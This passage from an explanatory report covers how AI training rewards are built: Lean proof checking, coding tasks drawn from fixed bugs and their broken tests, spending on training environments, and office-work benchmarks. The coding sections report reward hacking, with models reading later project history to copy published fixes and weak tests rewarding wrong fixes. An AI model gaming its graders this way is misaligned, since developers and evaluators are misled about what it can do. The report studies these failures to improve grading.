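Even one of those lines took some care. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, without a proof, to Mathlib. In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at 1. But every function in Lean must have a value at every point, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so their construction gives the zeta function a rather arbitrary value there of about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis didn't exclude this point, and two other mathematicians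 noticed the risk. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false only because of this value. The value isn't 0, so the omission was harmless, but the statement in Mathlib now excludes the point.

Most famous statements in modern mathematics need much more reading. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that weren't yet in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

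According to the post, Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is the right one. That is reasonable if a typical slip would make the theorem false, as with the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a proof is less reassuring if the slip makes the theorem weaker, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove. Rewarding a model for proving statements of its own choosing would strongly encourage such slips.

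People can also read too much into the words "checked in Lean". OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who only saw that the code passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

### Correct, but interesting?

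Kontorovich, who has edited a mathematics journal, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean helps only with the first judgment. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, however uninteresting that is. It also doesn't check who deserves credit for an idea. When OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the accompanying Lean proof left little doubt that the result was correct. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and how it had credited other people's ideas, and that the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

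A computer can verify a proof well before mathematicians understand it. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with help from three AI systems. The guide reduced the hypothesis to 13 further claims, none of which it fully proved. The computer had already checked the whole proof, but there was still no complete account that a mathematician could read.

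AI-written proofs also create work for the people who maintain the libraries. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already working to formalize. Avigad and colleagues report that the team tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional case and found it easier to start over, still with plenty of help from AI. The code was correct, but the theorems had never been much in doubt, and the team wanted a version that other people could build on.

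The volume alone makes careful review difficult. Mathlib's users took about nine years to assemble 2.5 million lines, and experts check what goes into it. At that pace, they would need about 47 years to add the 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. One response is Tau Ceti, a separate library of AI-written mathematics where people set the direction and AI does the reviewing. It launched in July 2026 and was larger than Mathlib by October. This approach spares Mathlib's reviewers, but it also produced the definitions in Axiom's theorem that nobody seems to have checked. An AI developer can now get formal proofs in enormous quantities, but the supply of definitions that people have good reason to trust grows much more slowly.

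### Could other fields have a Lean?

Mathematicians had largely agreed on their axioms and rules of inference long before anyone wrote a proof assistant. The Riemann proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean and widely accepted. Someone who rejects one of them can still agree about what follows from it. Another advantage, Langley points out, is that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as one exists. A proved theorem also stays proved, so work on the library accumulates, whereas each change to a piece of software can force someone to repair the proofs about it.

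These features belong to the domain, and spending could not have produced them. But they existed for decades while computers could check very little of modern mathematics, so the building was also necessary.

Law also has explicit rules, and a legal version of Mathlib could check whether a conclusion follows from them and an agreed set of facts. That might work quite well for calculating a tax bill. But suppose a tenant can recover a deposit only by leaving the flat in reasonable condition. The dispute will probably be about what counts as reasonable, and two competent lawyers can each reason without error from their own reading of the rule. Anyone who wrote a precise definition into the library would be deciding the case in advance.

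In biology, a program can check that a stretch of DNA codes for a certain protein, because the genetic code is a fixed table. But no agreed set of axioms implies that the protein will help a patient, so someone has to find out by experiment.

Economics falls in between. In June 2026, Axiom announced EconLib, a project to formalize economic theory in Lean. It can check whether a conclusion about prices follows from a model's assumptions, which is useful because economists do make mistakes in their proofs. It can't check whether buyers and sellers behave as the model assumes, which matters more to most people who want advice about prices.

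## Does code come with its own checks?

Running a program shows what it does, but not whether that is what anyone wanted. If a function returns a delivery charge of $12, running it doesn't show whether the charge should have been $15. Someone first has to write down the right charge for at least a few orders. So ordinary code is more like a maths problem that needs an answer key than like a Lean proof, where the theorem determines what counts as success.

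Code has some helpful properties that nobody had to add. It runs, often within seconds, and a program that crashes on ordinary input is clearly faulty. A developer can return a project to an earlier state by copying its files, which takes very few resources. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, kept 252 separate copies of software projects running on the spare capacity of the one machine that was training their model. Code therefore meets two of Karpathy's conditions for practice, being resettable and efficient, with almost no extra work, but the third condition, a reward, takes more.

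Programmers had already done much of that work for their own reasons. They write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and report an error if the result is wrong. They keep public lists of reported bugs, called issues. They also use software such as Git to record each version of a project, so they can see who changed what and undo mistakes. Open-source projects publish all of this, so AI developers could download it, just as Google DeepMind could download Mathlib.

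### From a repaired bug to a training task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned these records into a benchmark, and developers now build training tasks in much the same way. Each task starts with a bug that a programmer has already fixed:

1. The developer restores the project to its state just before the fix.
2. The model reads the issue and edits the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it.
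3. The grader runs the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. These show whether the bug is gone.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to see whether the model has broken anything else.
5. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Old code often won't run on a new machine, so someone also has to recreate the software it depends on. For SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs had professional engineers build these software environments, then collected tasks from pairs of consecutive versions of each project. Even then, some tasks are unusable. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and discarded 15% because the code wouldn't run or the tests were inconsistent with the programmer's own fix.

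### Reading the answer in the project's history

Resetting a copy of a project to an earlier version usually leaves the later versions in it, including the one with the fix. A model that can run commands can list every version and read the fix, even without internet access.

RL reinforces this behavior quickly. When Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the later versions, the model looked past the assigned version in about 5% of its attempts at step 10 and 99% at step 200. Looking ahead raised the average reward by 0.30, on a scale where a full success is worth 1.

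Developers can delete the later versions and block internet access, but it is easy to get this wrong. The deletion can fail without warning, and Liu and colleagues once trained for 240 steps before noticing that it had failed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using a separate AI agent to search for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers hadn't seen during training and that their clean-up didn't cover.

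The same weakness inflates test scores. Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model attempt 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It passed 65% with the history and internet available, and 50% without them. They also cite an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, that found one leading model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than the share of retrieved fixes, so the model could apparently have fixed most of those bugs itself.

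Cheating is harder to correct in training than in an evaluation. A developer can block the ways of cheating on an evaluation and run it again, but a model that has learned to look for the answer instead of solving the problem has to be retrained.

### Tests that reject good fixes and accept bad ones

Programmers write tests to protect a particular project, usually when they already know what the fix looks like. As a result, the tests can depend on details that a different but equally good fix wouldn't share.

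OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that include the types of a program's variables. The programmer who fixed it happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the tests refer to the function by that name. Because the name doesn't appear in the issue, a model can solve the problem completely and still fail the tests. In another task, the tests cover three issues that the programmer fixed at once, but the model is given only one of them.

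These tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that passed the expert review of SWE-bench. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full set. Models sometimes pass the faulty tasks because the answers were in their pretraining data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the tests required.

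OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some had the same faults as tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while others had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

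The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Weak tests or copying could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the project history. AI has probably still improved quickly at coding, but this score is poor evidence of how quickly.

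In training, weak tests can reinforce wrong fixes. Suppose that two of eight attempts fix a bug, and two others contain a wrong fix that the tests accept. If the tests had rejected the wrong fixes, GRPO would have given each one an advantage of −0.58. Instead, it gives each one +1.00, the same as a real fix, so the update makes the wrong fixes more likely.

Tests that accept wrong code seem to be common. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write plausible but wrong fixes for 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks. In 30% of the tasks, a wrong fix got full reward. One task was to make a documentation tool process whole folders. A fix that looked only for files ending in .md or .rst passed, even though it ignored the user's choice of file types. Some of the tests also had bugs. One was apparently meant to check that a list had exactly one item, but it passed if the list had any items.

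The agent then strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on almost all of them, one graded by the original tests and the other by the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the copy with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The other copy never got above 55.5% in 350 steps, even though it appeared to master more of its training tasks. Both copies trained on the same tasks, so the stronger tests probably explain the difference, although they ran most of their comparisons only once.

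This is good evidence for the choice explanation. The tests that programmers left behind were mediocre graders, and some extra work made them better. That work took few resources, since an open model with 27 billion parameters did it, typically by adding about 30 lines of test code per task. But it was easy partly because the model could run each new test on both the broken code and a known fix, and a developer trying to improve a grader for business plans would have no equivalent of either.

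### Code that works but that maintainers would reject

A proposed change to a project, called a pull request or PR, can pass even a good set of tests and still be one that the maintainers who run the project don't want to merge (accept). METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens.

METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told who or what had written each one. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted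 score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by the maintainers than when graded by the tests. Their scores from the maintainers also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that result is weak and largely disappears if only the best model at each date is counted.

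Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were too long, badly written or inconsistent with the rest of the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of 18 tasks, also found that agents often wrote working code that had to be tidied up before anyone could use it.

METR doesn't see this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after review. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though they would normally expect a programmer to supply them.

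The results fit Karpathy's complaint about bloated code, because an ordinary test suite can't reward simplicity. If every attempt at a task passes, training doesn't favour the cleanest one. Good design also matters most months after the tests have run, when another programmer has to change the code.

But people can grade design if they decide to. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes that two newer benchmarks, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, combine tests with rubrics for qualities such as maintainability. Code quality was also improving without any public sign that developers were rewarding it in training. In METR's study, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in quality. Anthropic may have rewarded quality in training, or the improvement may have come from better pretraining.

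### Grading code without running it

Some graders predict whether code works by reading it, without running it. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) argues for such graders mainly because code with good tests is scarce, even for programming contests. These graders also don't require setting up an environment, and they can comment on partial work that would fail every test.

These verifiers still need tests to identify correct code for their training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues collected solutions to 4,903 contest problems and ran each solution against about 25 tests. They then gave the verifier two to five solutions to a problem, exactly one of which had passed every test, and rewarded it for choosing that one. Writing out reasoning before choosing made little difference for a small verifier but was essential for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

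Wrong code can look a lot like right code. In the hardest part of the evaluation, the wrong solutions passed between 70% and 90% of their tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also point out that earlier verifiers easily make mistakes when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does, even though both versions would give the same result when run.

So far, having a model read and judge code seems to add only a little where good tests already exist. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three models each proposed a fix for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and a fourth model chose among the fixes. Random choices would have solved 76.1% of the tasks, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. The fourth model's choices solved 78.2%, which is about a quarter of the possible gain and only 1.4 points more than using the best of the three models every time.

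### Checks that help while the model works

Tests can be useful even if no developer turns them into a reward. A model that runs its code and gets an error can try again, and it can do this hundreds of times on one task.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, relies almost entirely on automatic scoring. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. Gemini models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions go into the prompts for the next round. The models' weights don't change, so the improvement comes from search, not training. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A computer can confirm such a result exactly without a known answer to compare it with.

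MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, shows the same process on ordinary software. A model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

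The models may have seen some of these programs in pretraining, but they also succeeded on several that showed no sign of memorisation. When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 had the top score at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much easy checking helps. Greenblatt considers software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and that need few new ideas. The estimate uses a model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it completes half the time would take a person.

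| Greenblatt's estimates | |
|---|---|
| Horizon on these tasks, March 2026 | Between a month and several years |
| Compared with METR's set of tasks | About 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100 |
| What Greenblatt had expected | About 4 times longer |
| Typical tasks inside AI companies, compared with METR's | 2 or 3 times shorter |
| Horizon on these tasks by the end of 2026 | Years to decades |
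| The same, if the model has to succeed 90% of the time | Hours or days |

The March estimate assumes a budget similar to what a person would cost. Partly because of this surprise, Greenblatt raised the estimated probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

Greenblatt bases the estimates partly on public demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, and partly on private experiments. In two of these experiments, AI agents worked on software projects that might take people three to 30 years of labour in total. After one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so readers can't judge how typical they are. The factor of 20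 is a rough personal estimate.

The proposed explanation is that developers can use checks that are easy to run as a reward in training, and the model can use them to find its own mistakes while it works. Models often make bad decisions, but on these tasks they can write a set of tests, see what fails and keep going, so they can recover from most mistakes. The length of a task matters less once a model can reliably notice and fix its errors.

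Greenblatt thinks being able to check answers helps models more at run time than during training. Models seem to do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the developer can check during training. The difference between those developer-checked tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller.

If this is right, graders in training explain less of code's lead than people usually think. But the two effects are hard to separate, because a model probably learns how to use a failed test by practising on tasks with tests. An experiment could help separate them by giving one model the same tasks with and without the ability to run its code, then repeating the comparison with a model that had never had RL on code.

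One objection is that these tasks are also unusually easy to split up. Someone rebuilding a program can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix that one thing, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A large team could finish the program this way even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the rest. On this view, the model's real horizon is closer to a few days or a week, and it completes months of work by doing many short tasks in a row. We should then expect much less from it on work that is hard to delegate.

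Greenblatt broadly accepts this, and agrees that the horizon could be only a few days if measured by how long each member of such a team would need. But an AI that could do a week's work at a time and hand it over cleanly to the next copy might still speed up research a lot.

Checking also remains relevant despite the objection. A team of strangers can divide up a program safely only if tests show when they have broken each other's work, so the tests help make the job easy to split.

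Greenblatt's experiments also included an AI research task whose results were easy to check but where people had already found most of the obvious improvements. The agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress on it. They could measure every attempt, but they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

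## Where have developers paid for graders, and why there?

AI developers got many of their first graders for mathematics and code almost for free, from answer keys, programmers' tests and the proof checker Lean. They now also buy graders from dozens of suppliers, which write tasks with a grader for each and build the simulated software in which a model attempts them.

The best account of prices in early 2026 comes from Barber and Denain's 18 interviews. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use costs roughly four to five times as much as sharing with competitors.

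The environment can be a separate expense. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complicated as the messaging app Slack can cost about $300,000. But one copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. If the Slack copy were used for 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the price of each. A coding environment often supports only one task, but it is relatively cheap to set up.

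Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power to train on one task. If the task itself costs $200, it accounts for 8% of the combined cost, and the developer may waste the other 92% if the task's grader is easy to fool. Paying $2,000 for the task instead raises the combined cost from $2,600 to $4,400, which is a reasonable price for a grader that works.

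Even well-paid people find good tasks hard to write. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Mechanize pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 of salary per task. Experts normally spend their time making tasks harder, because the leading models already solve most of the tasks they first think of. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. For example, a supplier has to make sure its contractors aren't getting a language model to write the tasks.

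Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work. In an interview for *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), he estimated that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. At that pace they would be eight to 16 times as complex after two years. So a developer can't expect the finance graders it buys to last the way a proved theorem in Mathlib does.

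### How much have developers spent?

Figures for Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and that this will likely grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would keep that spending under $500 million. Both figures may be right, because Anthropic may not spend what it discussed, and the lower estimate leaves out other suppliers and anything Anthropic builds itself.

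Sean Cai gives the highest estimate, $10–15 billion a year for each lab. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an article based on Cai's talk, notes that Cai doesn't establish what the figure includes.

Two more estimates come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, both reported second-hand. *AI淘金熱* (張, 2026) cites its estimate that each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on training data made by people. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许), a Chinese summary of a July podcast, cites its estimate that the leading labs will together spend well over $10 billion on data for RL environments in 2026. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the second includes much more in-house work or spending rose very quickly.

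Suppliers' sales offer a rough check:

| Supplier | What it sells | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Experts' work and environments | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | Finished data sets and environments | Over $350 million a year, up from about $20 million a year earlier |
| Fleet | Copies of apps such as Salesforce and Excel | Over $60 million a year, up from $1 million |
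| Halluminate | Finance environments | "Mid-eight figures" a year |

The Mercor figure comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information also reported Fleet's growth, citing an unnamed source. The annual rates for Fleet and Halluminate extrapolate from a single quarter's sales, so they may overstate what a fast-growing company earns in a year.

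In Sequoia Capital's event recording *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host said that Mercor's annual sales rate had since doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. At that rate, the four companies together sell roughly $2.5 billion a year. The table omits several large suppliers, such as Surge and Turing, and everything that developers build in-house. An industry total of $10 billion is therefore possible, but $10–15 billion for each lab is hard to believe unless it covers much more than tasks and environments.

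These sums are still small compared with spending on computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A billion dollars a year for environments would be about 2.5% of that rate, although much of the computing power serves customers rather than training. The leading developers could probably afford far more graders than they buy, and the limit seems to be how many good ones anyone can make.

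### When is a test cheaper than an expert?

Suppose a test costs $1,000 to write and an expert would charge $50 to grade one attempt. The test pays for itself after 20 attempts.

Training uses far more attempts than that. If a developer has the model attempt the task 64 times, the expert charges $3,200 to grade them. If the developer returns to the task five times during training, the expert has 320 attempts to grade and charges $16,000. The test still costs $1,000, plus a small amount for the computing power to run it.

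The same sum works for any grader. If it costs $C$ to build and an expert charges $h$ per attempt, it pays for itself after $C/h$ attempts:

| Cost of the grader | Expert's charge per attempt | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | 20 |
| $20,000 | $50 | 400 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 20 |

In the second row, 320 attempts wouldn't be enough to recover the cost of the grader, so the developer would do better to pay the expert. The third row might describe a lawyer who needs several hours to review each attempt at a contract. Even a very expensive grader pays for itself almost at once in that case.

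Automatic graders save the most money in fields where human judgment is expensive, such as law and medicine. These savings explain why developers want automatic graders, but not why they began with mathematics and code. The savings also depend on the grader being as accurate as the expert, which is much easier to achieve for arithmetic or a sorting program than for a contract. A $20,000 contract grader that rewards clauses a good lawyer would strike out isn't worth the money, however many attempts it grades.

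### Why did mathematics and code come first?

According to Barber and Denain, developers began with mathematics and code, then moved on to office tasks, which the industry calls enterprise workflows. Examples include filing an expense report, updating customer records and making a pivot table (a summary table) in a spreadsheet. One founder expected these tasks to "explode" in 2026.

That forecast has held up well. Fleet has grown, and the startup Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July for environments that train and test agents, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Individual researchers from the same three companies also invested in Halluminate, so people close to the buyers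 apparently expect demand to last. Suppliers are also moving into particular professions, most clearly finance, and Wu expects them to specialise further because simulating a banker's work is so different from simulating a programmer's.

Ease of grading explains the start of this sequence fairly well. A mathematics task needs a problem and an answer, and usually no environment. But if ease were the only factor, mathematics would remain the largest category, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought it might be shrinking. A founder explained that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than some other tasks do. There may also be fewer mathematics problems left that have known answers and are still hard enough for models to learn from.

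Work on code kept growing, and the obvious reason is money. Coding brings in over 70% of the leading labs' API revenue (what customers pay per token to use a model), according to 许. Labs will now pay more than $10,000 for a single top-quality coding task. 張 reports that coding data is among the most sought-after products at Snorkel AI, even though the company's experts also cover law and medicine.

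However, coding may sell well partly because developers invested in it early. The same podcast summary attributes Anthropic's success with paying customers to investing early and aggressively in coding data, and to its focus on businesses. Revenue in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about why developers chose code in 2024, though it helps explain why they keep investing in it.

Developers could also judge code themselves, because they employ many programmers, who can write tasks, notice unfair tests and recognise cheating. Barber and Denain list such in-house expertise, for example in AI research, among the reasons to build environments internally instead of buying them. By contrast, Halluminate had to recruit working deal professionals to write and review its tasks on company acquisitions.

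Prestige, which Toner mentions, probably motivated developers more in mathematics than in code. Few customers need Olympiad proofs, but a gold medal attracts a lot of attention.

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Office software fits both descriptions but came later. For simple office tasks, the delay seems to be due more to a lack of training environments than to the nature of the work. A program can mark a pivot table by comparing it with a reference solution, much as it would compare an answer in mathematics with a key. But someone first has to build a working copy of the spreadsheet program, fill it with realistic data and write the tasks. One lab researcher said that most people get AI to write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

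The companies that own the software also influence where developers build graders. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks. Amazon, however, sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. When an owner refuses access, a developer can try to build a copy of the software, but the copy will be less faithful without the owner's help.

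### Checkable tasks that don't sell

If developers' choices matter, models should do badly at some easily checked tasks, because nobody trained them on those tasks, as Karpathy suspects.

Models famously used to miscount the letters in "strawberry". A program can grade letter counting perfectly and generate as many examples as anyone wants, but no customer would pay for the skill. Karpathy says the failure "has now been patched", without explaining how. Developers may have trained models on letter counting once the mistake became embarrassing. But models also learned in the meantime to reason step by step, and a model that spells a word out before counting will usually get it right without special practice. The example fits the choice explanation, but general progress could also explain the improvement.

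TinyZero, a small project from January 2025, is better evidence because the researchers changed the training deliberately. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used RL to teach small language models Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 with 3 × 5 + 9. A program can check any answer without an answer key by doing the arithmetic and confirming which numbers the player used.

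With about $30 of computing power, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to try a combination, check whether it hit the target, and try another if it missed. Nobody showed the model how to search, whereas OpenAI reportedly improved GPT-4's chess by adding game records to imitate. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to guess and stop when given the same task and grader, so the starting model also mattered.

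Wei and Karpathy would both predict this quick improvement on a neglected task. But Countdown is arithmetic, so it is about as close to mathematics as a neglected task can be. Reasoning Gym, a public collection of generated puzzles with automatic checks, is a limited test of neglected work for much the same reason. Success on such puzzles doesn't show that RL would work equally well for a neglected job with clear outcomes, such as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's example of railroad conductor, which would also require a good simulator.

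At an investors' event, Karpathy declined to give founders any examples of valuable tasks that the leading labs have missed. This is understandable, since anyone who knows of such a task has a good reason to keep it secret. So the cases that would best settle the question are the least likely to become public before someone has made money from them.

### Office work before and after the investment

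Office work is a test with much more money behind it. OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks that a model completes by operating ordinary desktop software, and a program checks the result. OpenAI released GDPval, which experts grade, in September 2025. Here is how the scores line up with what is known about investment:

| Date | Investment | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Little sign of a market in office environments | OSWorld: 12% |
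| May 2025 | Anthropic signs contracts for coding and computer-use environments during the year | OSWorld: 42% |
| September 2025 | The Information reports Anthropic's $1 billion discussions | OSWorld: 61%; GDPval: 48% |
| February 2026 | Nearly half of Scale AI's new data-training projects involve RL environments | GDPval: 74% |

The first OSWorld score is from the paper that introduced the test, which also reported that people scored 72%. The next two are Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test's makers repaired many of the tasks in July 2025, so the 2024 score isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

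If the reported scores are taken at face value, the best OSWorld score rose by about 2.3 points a month up to May 2025 and by 4.8 points a month over the next four months. GDPval scores then rose by 26 points in five months. This roughly fits the choice explanation, since developers bought environments for a kind of work that had lagged, and scores rose quickly.

The dates are too imprecise to show more than that. Anthropic signed its contracts sometime in 2025. The 61% score came out in the same month as the report of the $1 billion discussions, before the company could have spent much of such a budget. Most of the rise from 12% to 42% may have come before developers bought many office environments.

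Even perfect dates would not prove that the environments caused the improvement, because much else changed at the same time. Models became better at reasoning and at reading images, and both help with a spreadsheet on a screen. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) credited the major gains of the preceding months to more computing power for RL. The two explanations partly overlap, since developers need tasks to use that computing power on. But most of it could have gone into coding tasks, with office work benefiting as a side effect.

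Developers also look to buy tasks on which their model has just begun to succeed, and the model was probably about to improve on those anyway.

Even if the purchases did help, the improvement may not have come from the grader. Barber and Denain found that developers also use environments to produce good examples for a model to imitate, which needs only one successful attempt at a task. This is especially useful where successes are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Their interviewees considered RL the main use, but one founder, asked how much customers used environments for each purpose, said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

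The tests may exaggerate the improvement too. SemiAnalysis argues that experts who have to invent a difficult spreadsheet task from scratch often produce something contrived, and that most GDPval tasks are unnaturally over-specified. Suppliers face the same pressure to invent difficult tasks when they write them for training. If the training and test tasks both spell out every requirement, as no real client would, training could raise test scores without helping much with real office work.

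Progress on freelance work fits the choice explanation poorly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold between February and November 2026, but much of the index consists of multimedia projects, and the known purchases of graders are mostly for code, office software and finance. Developers may have built environments for multimedia work in-house without announcing it. If they didn't, a field can improve very quickly without much investment in its own graders.

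A developer could get a much clearer answer by training two copies of one model with the same computing power, one on spreadsheet tasks and the other on additional coding tasks. People who had written neither set of tasks would then test both copies on real office work. The leading labs have presumably run experiments like this, since they have to decide what to buy, so their continued purchases are some evidence that the environments help. Wu says that four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers of Halluminate, and that its reported revenue comes only from work already delivered and paid for.

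AI models still have much room to improve in finance. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, based on anonymised private-equity deals, and the best averaged 51%. In one task, the model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Across the test, models left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later message had replaced.

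Halluminate builds training environments around weaknesses like these, so testing models on the same 88 tasks in a year could show whether they have improved. A higher score would be most convincing as evidence that the environments helped if models had improved less on equally difficult work for which nobody had sold the labs an environment.

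## How do rubrics and model judges reward open-ended work?

Most requests to AI models have no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of use is open-ended, such as advice, explanations, brainstorming and stories. RLHF can train a model on these requests, but its reward model combines everything people like about an answer into one number, with no explanation.

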